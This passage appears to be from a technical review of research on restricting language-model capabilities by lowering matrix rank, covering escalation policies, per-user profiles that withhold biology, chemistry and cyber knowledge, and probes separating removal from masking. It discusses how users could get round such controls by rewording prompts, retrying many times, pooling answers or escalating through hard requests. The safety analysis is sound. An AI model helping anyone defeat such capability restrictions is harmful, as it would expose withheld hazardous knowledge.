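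Lowering the rank can even improve accuracy. Vanagas and colleagues lowered the rank of individual matrices in Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model, and measured accuracy on several groups of questions. Accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by as much as 4.3 percentage points. Some of these gains are probably noise, but nesting does not rule out real ones. Rauba and colleagues still expect average accuracy to rise with the level, and in their experiments it generally does.

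### Five ways to choose a level

Rauba and colleagues compared five allocation policies:

1. **Full level.** Every request runs at the highest rank.
2. **Lowest level.** Every request runs at the lowest rank.
3. **Fixed level.** The provider tries each available rank on a validation set, picks the smallest one that reaches the required accuracy, and uses it for every request.
4. **Stepwise escalation.** A request starts at the lowest rank and moves up one level at a time while the model is too uncertain.
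5. **Jump escalation.** A request starts at the lowest rank and, if the model is too uncertain, goes straight to the full level.

Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the model's most likely answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the model at rank 56 gives "true" a probability of 0.6. The uncertainty is 0.4, so stepwise escalation runs the prompt again at rank 112. If the probability rises to 0.75 there, the uncertainty is 0.25, still above the threshold, and the prompt runs again at rank 224. If the probability then reaches 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the request stops after three forward passes. If the model is confident but wrong at rank 56, the system returns the wrong answer without escalating.

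The table gives results for Qwen on substring search, averaged over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. Accuracy and rank are percentages of their full-level values. The largest number of passes for stepwise escalation is based on the assumption that it can go through all five ranks for which the paper reports accuracy.

| Policy | Accuracy kept | Average rank used | Forward passes per request |
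|---|---|---|---|
| Full level | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Lowest level | 78% | 6% | 1 |
| Fixed level | 94% | 33% | 1 |
| Stepwise escalation | 90% | 20% | 1 to 5 |
| Jump escalation | 90% | 39% | 1 or 2 |

Stepwise escalation used the least rank of the three policies designed to meet a target. Jump escalation did worse than the fixed level in every column, with lower accuracy, a higher average rank and more passes. Jump escalation did better on length comparison, where it used 43% of Qwen's rank against 54% for the fixed level, but its accuracy was three points lower.

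The comparison is slightly unfair to the fixed level, because escalation has an adjustable threshold and can land closer to a target. The averages in the paper are consistent with a choice of five ranks: 896, 448, 224, 112 and 56. If so, the fixed level's average rank of 299 must come from using rank 224 for the two lower targets and 448 for the highest. The model scored 90.3% at rank 224, so the policy overshot the 80% target by about ten points because it had no suitable rank between 112 and 224. Nested factors offer every rank in between, and a provider who used them could probably lower the fixed level's average.

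Stepwise escalation had a clear advantage over the fixed level in four of the nine pairs of model and task, where it used 46% to 61% as much rank and lost one to four points of accuracy. In four others (all three tasks on Llama, and length comparison on Pythia), the lowest rank was good enough for every target, so there was almost nothing to allocate. In the last, Qwen on balanced brackets, the two policies used about the same rank.

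### What the extra passes cost

A low average rank can understate the computation used, because a request that escalates also runs the failed attempts. On the ladder above, a request that ends at rank r has used 56 + 112 + … + r = 2r − 56 units of rank in total. Stepwise escalation on substring search ended at an average rank of 178. If that figure counts only the pass that produced the answer, the average total is 2 × 178 − 56 = 300, almost the same as the fixed level's 299. The unadjusted parts of the network also run again on every pass, so escalation would use more computation than the fixed level, with lower accuracy.

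On this task, saving computation is no reason to prefer escalation. With escalation, the average answer comes from a weaker model, which justifies the method only if it makes the system safer.

Other researchers have found more efficient ways to match computation to difficulty. Escalation resembles cascading, in which a system tries a small model first and calls a larger one if the answer looks poor. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of such systems, also describes routers that choose a model before any model has answered. One of these, IRT-Router, estimates each model's ability and each query's difficulty.

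*Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) applies the idea within a single compressed model, using a trained router to select ranks for each prompt. Similar prompts led to similar selections, so the system can store the selections for a set of representative prompts and look up the nearest one instead of running the router. The selection also changed little as the reply grew, with an overlap above 0.86 over 60 tokens, so the system can choose once per reply. An access-control system could use both shortcuts. They would also address the practical problem that uncertainty is easy to define for a true-or-false answer but much harder to define for several paragraphs of text.

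### Difficulty is not permission

Rauba and colleagues argue that their method is a form of access control, not just a way to save computation. They argue that when a technique skips layers or stops early, a user can still reach the full model by retrying enough times. At a reduced rank, they say, repeated prompting cannot recover a suppressed capability "without escalation".

Under an uncertainty rule, the prompt triggers the escalation, regardless of who sends it. Suppose a vetted virologist asks a simple question about her field and an anonymous user asks a difficult one. The virologist gets rank 56, because the model is sure of its answer at that rank, and the anonymous user gets the full level. A low level restricts users only on the requests it fails, and escalation is meant to make those requests succeed. Similarly, a computer account that gained administrator rights whenever a command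 failed without them would violate least privilege, even if it ran with few rights most of the time.

Average rank is a misleading measure for the same reason. Jump escalation on substring search used an average rank of 353. If each request ends at either 56 or 896, about 35% must have run at the full level. The fixed policy never went above 448. Someone trying to extract something dangerous is limited by the highest level they can reach, so the fixed policy restricts them more even though stepwise escalation has the lower average.

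Escalation has some security value because, if most requests run at a low level, a filter that fails on one of them exposes less of the model's ability. This could help when a casual conversation goes wrong, but it offers little protection against a person whose harmful request is difficult enough to trigger escalation.

Their argument about repeated attempts also needs a qualification. If a behaviour has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

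1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a probability p of one in a thousand of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. Rauba and colleagues use this calculation against filters, which leave the model's own p unchanged. It also applies to a model with reduced rank, because a language model gives every token some probability at any rank. Reducing the rank helps only as far as it lowers p. If p falls to one in a million, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 0.1%. True-or-false tasks don't measure how far p falls for a long, specialised answer, which is the case that matters for misuse.

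### Bringing the user into the decision

None of this is a flaw in the three-part design, and Rauba and colleagues would say that it concerns only one simple allocator. They list the user's role and risk tier among an allocator's possible inputs. They treat the allocator and the enforcer as separate problems, so better signals can be added later without changing the weights.

The simplest repair is to let the user's identity set a ceiling and let difficulty decide only what happens below it:

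g = the smaller of (the user's ceiling) and (the level the request needs).

If an anonymous user had a rank ceiling of 224, a hard request would move from rank 56 to 112 to 224 and stop there, even if the model were still uncertain. A laboratory with a ceiling of 896 could continue up to 896. Rauba and colleagues say their design supports ceilings, but they did not test any.

Security researchers outside this line of work draw the same distinction. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a framework for controlling what AI agents may do, separates a system's ability to do something from its authority to do it, and neither implies the other. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) holds that an access decision must consider both the user's permissions and the knowledge a question requires. However, it trains the language model to make that decision itself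 while it answers, so the rule is a learned behaviour, the kind of safeguard that Rauba and colleagues set out to replace.

Hernandez (2025), in *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, takes a stricter view of least privilege. The developer specifies what knowledge and capabilities a system should keep, and the system restricts everything else by default, because nobody can foresee every attack or unwanted ability. An allocator driven by difficulty has no such list, so although it starts at a low capability level, it will release any capability if the request is hard enough.

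In the most direct follow-up, Vanagas and colleagues observe that the original experiments had, in effect, a single user from whom nothing was withheld. In their design, a gateway identifies the user or API key and attaches a profile, which lists a level for each adjustable matrix. The enforcer applies that profile to every request. Roland and colleagues also adjust capability for each user, but their modular models do this by switching modules on or off according to the user's need and trust.

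A static profile of this kind is less efficient than an allocator that adapts to each request, but the user can't change it by rewording a prompt, because the prompt plays no part in choosing it. An attacker would have to obtain someone else's credentials or persuade the provider to grant a better profile. Vanagas and colleagues say that adding request-time signals would recover the per-request allocator. They have not tested that combination either, so there is still no measurement of how an allocator with both a ceiling and escalation would perform.

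Weaker signals would also cause problems. Users can disguise their location, and browsing history is poor evidence of whether someone should have access to advanced chemistry. Rauba and colleagues warn that the same mechanism could be used for hidden censorship or discriminatory tiers of access, and they want any real deployment to include transparency and outside testing.

A ceiling on one overall rank would still affect answers to a hard question about viruses much as it affects answers to an equally hard one about tax law. On a model like Llama, the ceiling might have to be very low before the model could no longer answer either. To withhold one subject and leave the others usable, a profile has to reduce the rank of some matrices and leave the rest unchanged.

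## Withholding a chosen subject and combining restrictions

A provider who wants to withhold chemistry but keep physics has to find the matrices chemistry depends on most. Rauba and colleagues looked for them in the version of Qwen2.5-0.5B whose nested MLP factors they had trained on about a billion tokens of general text, so the training did not single out any subject.

### Mapping the effect of each matrix

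Rauba and colleagues lowered the rank of one MLP matrix in one block, left all the others at full rank, and tested the model on MMLU questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. They repeated this for every block and each of the three MLP projections, at several ranks from 716 out of 896 down to 44. This produced a sensitivity map, a grid that gives the change in accuracy for each subject and block.

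A grid with hundreds of cells will contain some large changes by chance. The grid therefore shows only the cells that passed a standard statistical correction for multiple tests, set so that on average at most 5% of the effects kept are false.

At moderate ranks, few cells in the grid remained significant after the correction. Lowering the rank of most matrices had no measurable effect, but lowering a few clearly reduced performance on particular subjects. At the lowest ranks, effects appeared across much of the grid. The strongest effects in Qwen were concentrated at certain depths, often in early blocks, while those in Llama-3.2-1B were spread more widely. A separate map therefore has to be made for each model.

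### Searching for a combination

Lowering one matrix rarely removes much of a subject, so the provider has to find several that work together. Rauba and colleagues scored each combination as follows, with accuracies written as fractions:

score = (mean accuracy on subjects to keep) − 2 × (mean accuracy on subjects to withhold) − 100 × (drops of more than 0.01 on subjects to keep, counting only the excess and adding them up).

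Suppose a combination lowers chemistry from 0.50 to 0.40 and leaves everything else unchanged. The combination's score rises by 0.20. If it also lowers physics by 0.03, the penalty is 100 × 0.02 = 2, ten times the gain from chemistry. The search will therefore reject almost any combination that noticeably reduces performance on a subject the provider wants to keep.

They took candidates from the single-matrix measurements. A candidate had to cost the withheld subjects at least one point on average and the others at most one point. They kept the best 20 matrices, with up to two ranks for each, and ran a beam search:

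1. Start with every matrix at full rank.
2. Extend each combination kept so far by lowering one more matrix.
3. Score all the new combinations and keep the best eight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until up to nine matrices are lowered.

Finally, they adjusted the ranks in the best combination one matrix at a time. Unlike adding the best matrix at each step, a beam search can recover from an early choice that looks good alone but combines poorly.

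The search found some combinations that lowered accuracy on chemistry and others that lowered it on both chemistry and biology. Each needed reductions in only a few matrices. Rauba and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on the other subjects and say that many different combinations work. They consider this overwhelming evidence that selective control is feasible.

That is too strong, because they describe no separate set of questions for measuring the winning combination. A search picks the combination with the best score, which is partly luck. Suppose a setting has no real effect on chemistry but changes 40 of the model's 200 answers, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The net change is typically about 6 questions, or 3 points, in either direction. If the search tries 100 such settings, and their errors are independent, the best one will appear to suppress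 chemistry by about 8 points, even though its expected effect on new questions is zero.

With 20 matrices and two ranks each, the beam search could score up to about 2,000 combinations. They overlap, so their errors are far from independent, but a combination could still easily score well by luck. The penalty on other subjects makes this worse because it also selects for combinations that happen to do well on the particular physics questions in the set. The size of the effect can be trusted only if the final measurement uses questions that were not used in the search.

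### A profile for every user

Vanagas and colleagues took this precaution when they tested their per-user profiles, a scheme they call capability-gated deployment. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 blocks with three MLP matrices each. Each of these 84 matrices can run at ten levels, so there are 10⁸⁴ possible profiles.

They state the provider's task as an optimisation problem. The provider chooses a profile for each user so that total collateral loss is as small as possible, under three conditions:

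- On every subject withheld from a user, the model's accuracy is close to chance, and so is that of a probe reading its internal state.
- On the tasks a user needs, accuracy falls by no more than a set tolerance.
- If several users might cooperate, any subject withheld from all of them stays out of reach when they pool their answers.

The guarantees assume query access only.

Rauba and colleagues' nested training lowers all the adjustable matrices to the same rank, but a profile for one subject lowers only a few of them, so the model would run in states it had never been trained in. Vanagas and colleagues changed the procedure to cover such states. Every training step still includes a run at the full level. Half of the time, the second run uses one common rank as before. The other half, it lowers one to three randomly chosen matrices, each to its own random level. The whole study takes about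 45 GPU-hours for one model, including 23 for this training. Adding a user later requires a new search but no new training.

### Predicting every level in one pass

Measuring all 84 matrices at nine reduced levels takes 756 evaluations for each set of questions. Vanagas and colleagues decide which evaluations to run by using an estimate, called an attribution, that takes less computation.

The estimate starts from the margin, which says how far the model favours the correct answer over the alternatives. A positive margin means the model answers correctly. Lowering a matrix from R pairs of factors to r removes pairs r + 1 to R from its output. If aⱼ is row j of the first factor and bⱼ is column j of the second, pair j adds (aⱼ · xₜ) × bⱼ to the output for token t. Let gₜ be the gradient of the margin with respect to that output, meaning how much the margin rises for a small increase in each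 entry. The contribution of pair j to the margin is then approximately

sⱼ = the sum over tokens t of (aⱼ · xₜ) × (gₜ · bⱼ),

and the predicted change in the margin at level r is

Δm ≈ −(sᵣ₊₁ + sᵣ₊₂ + … + s_R).

The small layer used earlier to explain nested factors has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). For the input (1, 3, 0), its rows produce 2 and 3, so the output is (5, 3) at rank 2 and (2, 0) at rank 1. Suppose the gradient is (0.1, 0.2). The second pair contributes 3 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.9, so dropping to rank 1 should lower the margin by 0.9. The outputs give the same answer, since they change by (−3, −3) and −3 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.9.

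One forward pass gives the numbers aⱼ · xₜ for every matrix, and one backward pass gives the gradients. Because sⱼ doesn't depend on the level, adding up the contributions backwards from the last pair gives a prediction for every level of every matrix.

The prediction assumes that the margin responds linearly, which is true only for small changes. Vanagas and colleagues checked it against 24 measured combinations of matrix and level. The predicted direction was correct in 92% of them, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the measured drops. Because the prediction underestimated the effect more as the reduction grew, they use it to choose candidates and never to report results.

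Some matrices matter for everything, so a large predicted drop does not make a matrix a good candidate. Selectivity accounts for this by taking the predicted damage to one subject, scaled by the model's usual margin on it, and subtracting the worst damage to any other measured subject. A positive value means the matrix matters more for the chosen subject than for any of the others.

In practice, the attribution helped less with picking the shortlist for a chemistry search than its formula might suggest. Adding candidates by predicted selectivity led to the same profile as using measured effects alone, and took 15% more evaluations. A random shortlist achieved 71% as much suppression and needed 2.8 times as many evaluations. Using the matrices that the attribution ranked as least selective was expected to fail, but still gave 7.4 points of suppression. These figures come from the questions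 used for searching, so luck inflates them. Even so, the last result suggests that accuracy on chemistry is easy to lower, and it raises doubts about how specific the profiles are.

### How much suppression survives on new questions

Vanagas and colleagues tried to withhold the three subjects in WMDP: biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To measure collateral loss, they used three nearby MMLU subjects (college biology, chemistry and computer science) and four distant ones (philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics). They split every set of questions in two before taking any measurements. They used only one part for the search and measured results on the other part once, at the end.

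Their score resembles the earlier one, with the same weights of 2 and 100, but it doesn't reward pushing accuracy below chance, because doing so would favour profiles that hide knowledge over profiles that remove it. The score also includes a predicted drop in fluency, and measured perplexity on general text must not exceed 1.10 times its full-level value.

They also tried to reduce the role of luck in choosing a winner by resampling the questions 1,000 times, scoring the finalists on each resample, and selecting the profile with the best lower quartile instead of the best single score. The profiles still lost half or more of their apparent effect on new questions.

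| Profile | Suppression on search questions | Suppression on held-out questions | Full-level accuracy above chance, held-out | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 40.1 points | 1.09× |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 22.8 points | 1.10× |
| Cyber | 3.4 points | −1.0 points | 16.6 points | 1.12× |

The model answers about 65% of the held-out biology questions correctly at the full level and about 61% under the biology profile. The biology profile removes less than a tenth of the ability the test can detect, and the chemistry profile removes a little under a quarter. Under the cyber profile, the model scores one point higher on cyber questions than at the full level. Vanagas and colleagues count a subject as withheld only when accuracy is within a small tolerance of chance, and none of the profiles comes close.

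Collateral loss was also worse on the held-out questions. The biology profile lowered accuracy on nearby subjects by 1.7 points, although it had seemed to improve accuracy by 2.9 points on the search questions.

Each profile's effect on the other subjects is stronger evidence against selective control. The next table gives held-out losses in points for single profiles and for combinations, which place several restrictions on one user at once.

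| Setting | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Nearby subjects | Distant subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology profile | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09× |
| Chemistry profile | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10× |
| Cyber profile | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.12× |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18× |
| Biology and cyber | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.22× |
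| Chemistry and cyber | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.27× |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37× |

All three profiles lower biology scores by almost exactly the same amount, and they differ little on chemistry. The published percentages imply that there were 245 held-out chemistry questions and that the model answered 13 fewer correctly with the chemistry profile, 12 fewer with the cyber profile and 11 fewer with the biology profile.

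The scheme is still somewhat selective, since the cyber profile lowers capability in biology and chemistry but not in distant subjects. But a vetted virologist who needed biology and was denied only chemistry would lose as much biology as someone denied biology, which the scheme was supposed to prevent.

Vanagas and colleagues found stronger profiles in other searches on the same model, with held-out suppression of 8.0 points for biology and 6.9 for chemistry. These figures also fell well short of the 11.8 and 19.0 points measured on the search questions, and the model kept about 80% of its above-chance score in biology and 70% in chemistry.

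### A second model

To check whether the results depend on the model, Vanagas and colleagues repeated the procedure on SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size from a different developer. The biology profile lowered biology accuracy by 10.1 points on the search questions and by 6.1 points on the held-out questions, or about a quarter of the model's above-chance accuracy. The cyber profile lowered cyber accuracy by 7.9 points in the search and by 2.5 on the held-out questions. The chemistry profile lowered chemistry accuracy by 7.4 points in the search but raised it by 4.1 on the held-out questions. Of the three held-out results, only biology was clearly distinguishable from zero.

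The method can weaken biology capability in both models, but searching makes the effect look larger than it is. The results differ for chemistry, which looked like the most successful case in Qwen3. Neither model had a cyber profile that met the perplexity limit.

### Why cyber was hard to withhold

A better search for matrices to reduce would probably not have solved the problem with cyber. Vanagas and colleagues measured all 756 single-matrix reductions, of which 586 stayed within the perplexity limit. For each, they computed the drop in the model's margin as a fraction of its usual margin on questions it answers correctly. For a strong reduction, at the 90th percentile, the drop was 0.197 for biology, 0.242 for chemistry and 0.079 for cyber, so the effect on cyber was about 36% of the average for the other two. Allowing more damage to perplexity did not close the gap.

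Part of the difference comes from the model's lower starting accuracy on cyber. At the full level, it answered 43.2% of the cyber questions correctly on the search part, against 67.6% for biology and 53.4% for chemistry, so it had fewer correct cyber answers to lose when a matrix was lowered. A repeat of the comparison used 87 questions per subject that the model had answered correctly, matched for its confidence. On these questions, cyber responded about as much as biology but still less than chemistry, which seems to have been unusually easy to disturb.

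They leave four explanations open:

- Cyber knowledge may be spread over so many matrices that lowering any one of them does little.
- It may sit mostly in the early pairs of factors, which even low levels keep.
- The model may compute it outside the MLPs, for example in attention, which none of these profiles touches.
- It may overlap with general ability, such as writing code, so that withholding it would always cost too much.

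A test found no clear evidence that cyber performance rises and falls with scores on a wider range of MMLU subjects than biology and chemistry performance does. This counts against a broad version of the last explanation, but those subjects include little code. A provider could reorder the factors if cyber ability is stored in the early pairs, or make the attention matrices adjustable too if it is stored there, but overlap with coding ability would be much harder to fix.

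### One user under two restrictions

To withhold both biology and chemistry from the same user, Vanagas and colleagues combine the profiles found for the two subjects by giving each matrix the lower of its two levels. The result is the meet of the two profiles. If one profile sets two matrices to ranks 512 and 2,048, and the other sets them to 1,024 and 256, the meet sets them to 512 and 256.

The opposite operation, the join, takes the higher level for each matrix, which here gives 1,024 and 2,048. It is the lowest setting that is at least as high as both profiles for every matrix. It represents what two users might achieve by sharing their answers.

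The biology profile lowers four matrices and removes 4,096 ranks, while the chemistry profile lowers five and removes 5,734. Two of these matrices are the same. The meet of the profiles lowers all seven distinct matrices and removes 7,782 ranks, and their join lowers only the shared two and removes 2,048. The meet and the join together remove as many ranks as the two profiles together, because at each matrix the meet takes the lower of the two profiles' levels and the join takes the higher.

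A provider would like to know that adding a chemistry restriction can't undo a biology restriction. This follows from one assumption, that accuracy never rises when levels fall:

1. At every matrix, the meet uses the lower of the two levels. It is therefore never above the level in the biology profile.
2. By the assumption, biology accuracy at the meet is no higher than under the biology profile.
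3. The same is true for the chemistry profile, so accuracy at the meet is no higher than the lower of the two.

If the biology profile had brought biology accuracy down to 27%, every further restriction would keep it at 27% or below. Providers could then find a profile for each subject once and combine them as needed. The proof also works if the assumption is only nearly true. If accuracy at the meet of two profiles never exceeds the lower of the two profiles' accuracies by more than 2 percentage points, biology accuracy could rise to 29% at most.

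### When lowering the rank raises accuracy

The assumption is false for single matrices. Accuracy increased in 383 of Vanagas and colleagues' 2,016 measurements, and others had seen such increases earlier.

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, lowered the rank of single matrices in ordinary language models by removing the smallest terms of their SVD. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, correctly answered 13.1% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, and 24.0% after they lowered the rank of one MLP matrix. They chose the matrix and rank using 20% of the questions and measured the result on the other 80%, so luck in the search doesn't explain the gain. The gains varied a lot between models and tasks. Llama 2 improved by only 2 points on the same test, and GPT-J did not improve at all on a harder set of questions with longer answers.

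The improvement was greatest for facts that seldom appeared in the training data. When GPT-J got such a question wrong, it often produced a common word like "the". After the reduction, it gave the correct name or place. Sharma and colleagues found that the smallest terms of the matrix, used on their own, produce either common words or wrong answers of the right kind. They suggest that these terms compete with the correct answer and that removing them lets the model give it.

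This matters for access control because the knowledge a provider wants to withhold is often rare and specialised. A reduction that makes the model slightly worse at predicting text overall could make some of that knowledge easier to get. Nested training trains the model at its reduced levels, which may lessen the problem, but the 383 increases occurred in a model trained this way.

Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, used the effect to adapt a model to a task quickly. They used 100 examples and one backward pass to calculate how the loss would change if each singular value changed slightly, then chose which matrices to reduce based on the result. By also splitting matrices into blocks of rows and reducing each block separately, they gained up to 24.6 points of accuracy. The calculation is close to the attribution that Vanagas and colleagues use, but it serves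 the opposite purpose. Anyone designing a profile has to consider that a cut chosen to hurt one subject may help another.

For combining profiles, the assumption needs to hold only between a meet and the profiles that make it up. Vanagas and colleagues tested this by combining 13 profiles for Qwen3 in pairs and triples across subjects, giving 180 comparisons. On the search questions, the meet suppressed a subject less than the original profile did in 102 comparisons, by up to 11 points. On the held-out questions, this happened in 35 comparisons, by at most 2.4 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. On average, combining profiles deepened suppression by 2.8 points for biology and chemistry and 1.8 points for cyber.

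The results on the search questions look worse because each profile was chosen partly for its luck on those questions, and lowering more matrices disturbs that luck. The evidence on held-out questions is weaker in SmolLM2, where a meet suppressed a subject less than the original profile did in 17 of 36 comparisons, although the median change was still towards deeper suppression.

Restrictions therefore seem to add up in practice, within a few points. But the profiles in these tests left most of the knowledge in place. Nobody has yet tested whether a profile that brings accuracy on a subject close to chance still does so when combined with others.

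### Users who pool their answers

Two users with different profiles can pass questions to each other. If either has good access to a subject, both do, so the provider has to judge a group by the join of its members' profiles.

In Qwen3, the cyber profile lowers none of the matrices that the biology and chemistry profiles lower, so its join with either one is the full level. The join of the biology and chemistry profiles still lowers two matrices, but it suppresses biology by only 3.0 points and chemistry by 1.2.

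This is acceptable if each user is allowed what the other is denied. The provider's concern is a subject withheld from both. Suppose one user is denied biology and chemistry, and another is denied biology and cyber. If the provider built both settings from the same biology profile, the level of each matrix at their join is

max(min(b, c), min(b, y)) = min(b, max(c, y)),

where b, c and y are its levels in the biology, chemistry and cyber profiles. The chemistry and cyber profiles have no reductions in common, so max(c, y) is always the full level, and the expression reduces to b. The join is exactly the biology profile, and the shared restriction survives. If the provider had instead run a separate search for each user, the two settings might have lowered different matrices. Their join could then be the full level, even though both users were denied biology.

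The join is still not a strict limit on what a group can do. Vanagas and colleagues prove that a group does at least as well as its best member, because it can send each subject to the member who is best at it, but they don't prove that the group can't outperform the model at the join. Two users who often get different questions right could do better together than either does alone if they could tell whose answer to trust, and the average accuracy of the model at the join does not rule this out.

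### When harmless profiles combine badly

The assumption that makes restrictions accumulate on a withheld subject also makes damage accumulate on the subjects a user is supposed to keep. When two restrictions are combined at their meet, the loss on those kept subjects is therefore at least as large as the larger of the two separate losses. Vanagas and colleagues show that there is no useful upper limit on the combined loss.

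Suppose the model answers every history question correctly with a margin of 1. The biology and chemistry profiles each lower every margin by 0.6. Either profile alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so all the answers are still correct. Under both profiles, the margin is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model gets every question wrong. Accuracy falls by 100 points even though each profile alone has a collateral loss of zero. A formula based only on the two separate losses can't usefully predict the combined loss, because it would have to allow for a total loss even when both are zero.

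In this example, the effects on the margin add, but accuracy falls only when the margin drops below zero. Real margins vary from question to question, so combining restrictions would normally push only some of them below zero. For the biology and chemistry profiles in Qwen3, the effects on held-out margins were roughly additive. Of 92 nearby-subject questions that the model answered correctly under each profile separately, it got 3 wrong under both together.

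SmolLM2 had a much worse result. No single profile changed accuracy on distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but combining all three lowered it by 17.1 points. The loss on the search questions was almost the same, at 17.0 points, so the search did not produce the loss. A provider who had tested each profile separately on philosophy and history would have had no warning of a loss this large.

All of the single SmolLM2 profiles and their combinations exceeded the perplexity limit of 1.10, so they were harmless only in their effect on these accuracy scores. Perplexity is also easier to predict than accuracy when profiles are combined. In Qwen3, the biology and cyber profiles raise it by factors of 1.09 and 1.12, which multiply to 1.22, the same as the measured value for their meet. For all three profiles, the product is 1.34 and the measured value is 1.37. If the factors roughly multiply,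 three profiles can stay within a combined limit of 1.10 only if their factors average about 1.03 or less. The biology profile alone used most of the limit and removed less than a tenth of the subject.

Searching for one profile that withholds several subjects at once works better than combining profiles found separately. Vanagas and colleagues report that a joint search found settings within the perplexity limit, while none of their 24 attempts to combine separate profiles stayed within it. But the provider can then no longer find each subject's profile once and reuse it. Three subjects give seven possible combinations of restrictions to search and test, and ten subjects give 1,023.

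## Whether a lower level removes knowledge or hides it

The same drop in accuracy can have two causes. Suppose an early block of a model retrieves a fact about a virus, and a late block turns that fact into the answer "B". Lowering the rank of the early block may stop the model from retrieving the fact at all, while doing the same to the late block may only mask the fact by breaking the step that puts it into the answer.

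Customers with only query access can't read the internal state, but they may still get around masking by rewording the prompt, because a different prompt can make the later blocks use the same fact in another way. A model that fails a multiple-choice question might reveal the answer if the user asks for a full sentence, a translation or a list of wrong answers. Rewording is much less likely to help if the model no longer retrieves the fact.

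Even removal lasts only for one forward pass here, since raising the level brings the ability back.

### A refusal and a low rank compared

Rauba and colleagues looked for masking in Pythia-1B, which they had trained with nested factors to judge whether brackets are balanced. They took three measurements at each rank:

- the model's accuracy with a normal prompt
- its accuracy with a prompt telling it not to answer and to write a poem about the moon instead
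- the accuracy of a linear probe, trained at that rank to read the correct answer from the last layer while the model processed the poem prompt

At rank 512 and above, the poem prompt brought the model's accuracy close to chance, but the probe was nearly as accurate as the model with the normal prompt. The model had worked out the answer, and the poem prompt had only kept it out of the reply. At rank 64 and below, the probe's accuracy fell close to chance, and the model's accuracy with the normal prompt fell sharply too.

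The high-rank result confirms that the probe can find an answer the model doesn't give. At low rank, both the probe and the model's answers to the normal prompt became less accurate. If a low rank only masked the answer, the probe would have stayed accurate, so this is fairly good evidence that at rank 64 the model no longer works out whether the brackets balance.

Pythia loses the ability to judge bracket items only at a very low rank, about 3% of the full 2,048. In the allocation experiments, it still judged 87% of them correctly at rank 128, the lowest level used, so a provider choosing among those levels would never have reached the point where the ability disappears.

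The experiment also has only one task, so it can't show selective removal. A model too damaged to process any text would give the same three results at rank 64. To show that a setting removes chemistry and keeps physics, researchers would need a chemistry probe that collapses and a physics probe that doesn't. Matching brackets is also a calculation on text in the prompt, whereas a fact about a virus has to come from the weights, so the two may fail at quite different ranks.

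Nested training gives some reason to expect removal, because it rewards correct answers at every rank. If a simple classifier could still read the answer from the last layers, training would push the model to give that answer. This argument is weaker for the single-subject profiles of Vanagas and colleagues, which lower the rank of more matrices than the mixed settings used in training.

### The masking gap

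They tested these profiles for masking by comparing two drops from the full level:

relative masking gap = (drop in the model's accuracy) − (drop in the probe's accuracy).

If the model and the probe both fall by 10 points, the gap is zero, which suggests the profile removed the knowledge. If the model falls by 10 points and the probe doesn't fall, the gap is 10 points and the profile has only masked the knowledge.

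The probe was a linear classifier that read the last layer at the position where the model gives its answer. Vanagas and colleagues trained it on the search questions, scored it on the held-out ones, and repeated this with five random seeds. As a control, they trained the same probe on shuffled answers to see how well it could do by memorisation alone.

A pure filter served as a comparison. It ran the model at the full level and then swapped the model's scores among the letters A, B, C and D. This makes the answers wrong but leaves the internal state untouched, so the masking gap is as large as it can be. The filter also shows why masking protects so little under query access. A customer who noticed that C always stood for A could undo the swap from the replies alone.

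The table gives each profile's gap as a share of the pure filter's gap. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies, as explained below.

| Profile | Search questions | Held-out questions | Held-out gap if all suppression were masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 11% | 13% | 9% |
| Chemistry | 53% | 7% | 23% |
| Cyber | 15% | −5% | −6% |

Vanagas and colleagues decided in advance to count a large held-out gap as masking. None of the three gaps was large, so they conclude that at usable settings the profiles "remove rather than mask", as far as a linear probe can detect.

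I don't think these percentages support that conclusion for biology.

The pure filter hides everything the model knows, while the profile lowers held-out accuracy by only 3.8 points. If the profile only hid knowledge, its gap would be 3.8 points. A filter that took the model from 65% to chance would have a gap of 40.1 points, so the profile's gap would be 9% of the filter's, or less if swapping the letters pushed the filter's accuracy below chance. The measured 13% is therefore about what we would expect if the profile had removed no knowledge.

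The cyber profile did not suppress held-out performance, so there was no effect to classify as removal or masking. Only the chemistry figures favour removal, at 7% against an expected 23%, but the chemistry probe was weak. At the full level, it found the correct answer 34.3% of the time, while the model answered 47.8% correctly. After subtracting chance accuracy, the probe's score was about 40% of the model's, so it could easily have missed masked knowledge. Vanagas and colleagues acknowledge that the probe failed their minimum standard, and they use only the change in its accuracy.

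They also trained a separate probe for every block. If a profile removed knowledge, probe accuracy should have dropped at the blocks it lowered, but the knowledge passed through them and was still readable at the last layer. This fits the model's scores. Under the biology profile it still answers about 61% of the questions correctly, so most of the knowledge must still be in its internal state. Whether the profile removes knowledge or hides it is therefore a question only about the few points of accuracy that were lost.

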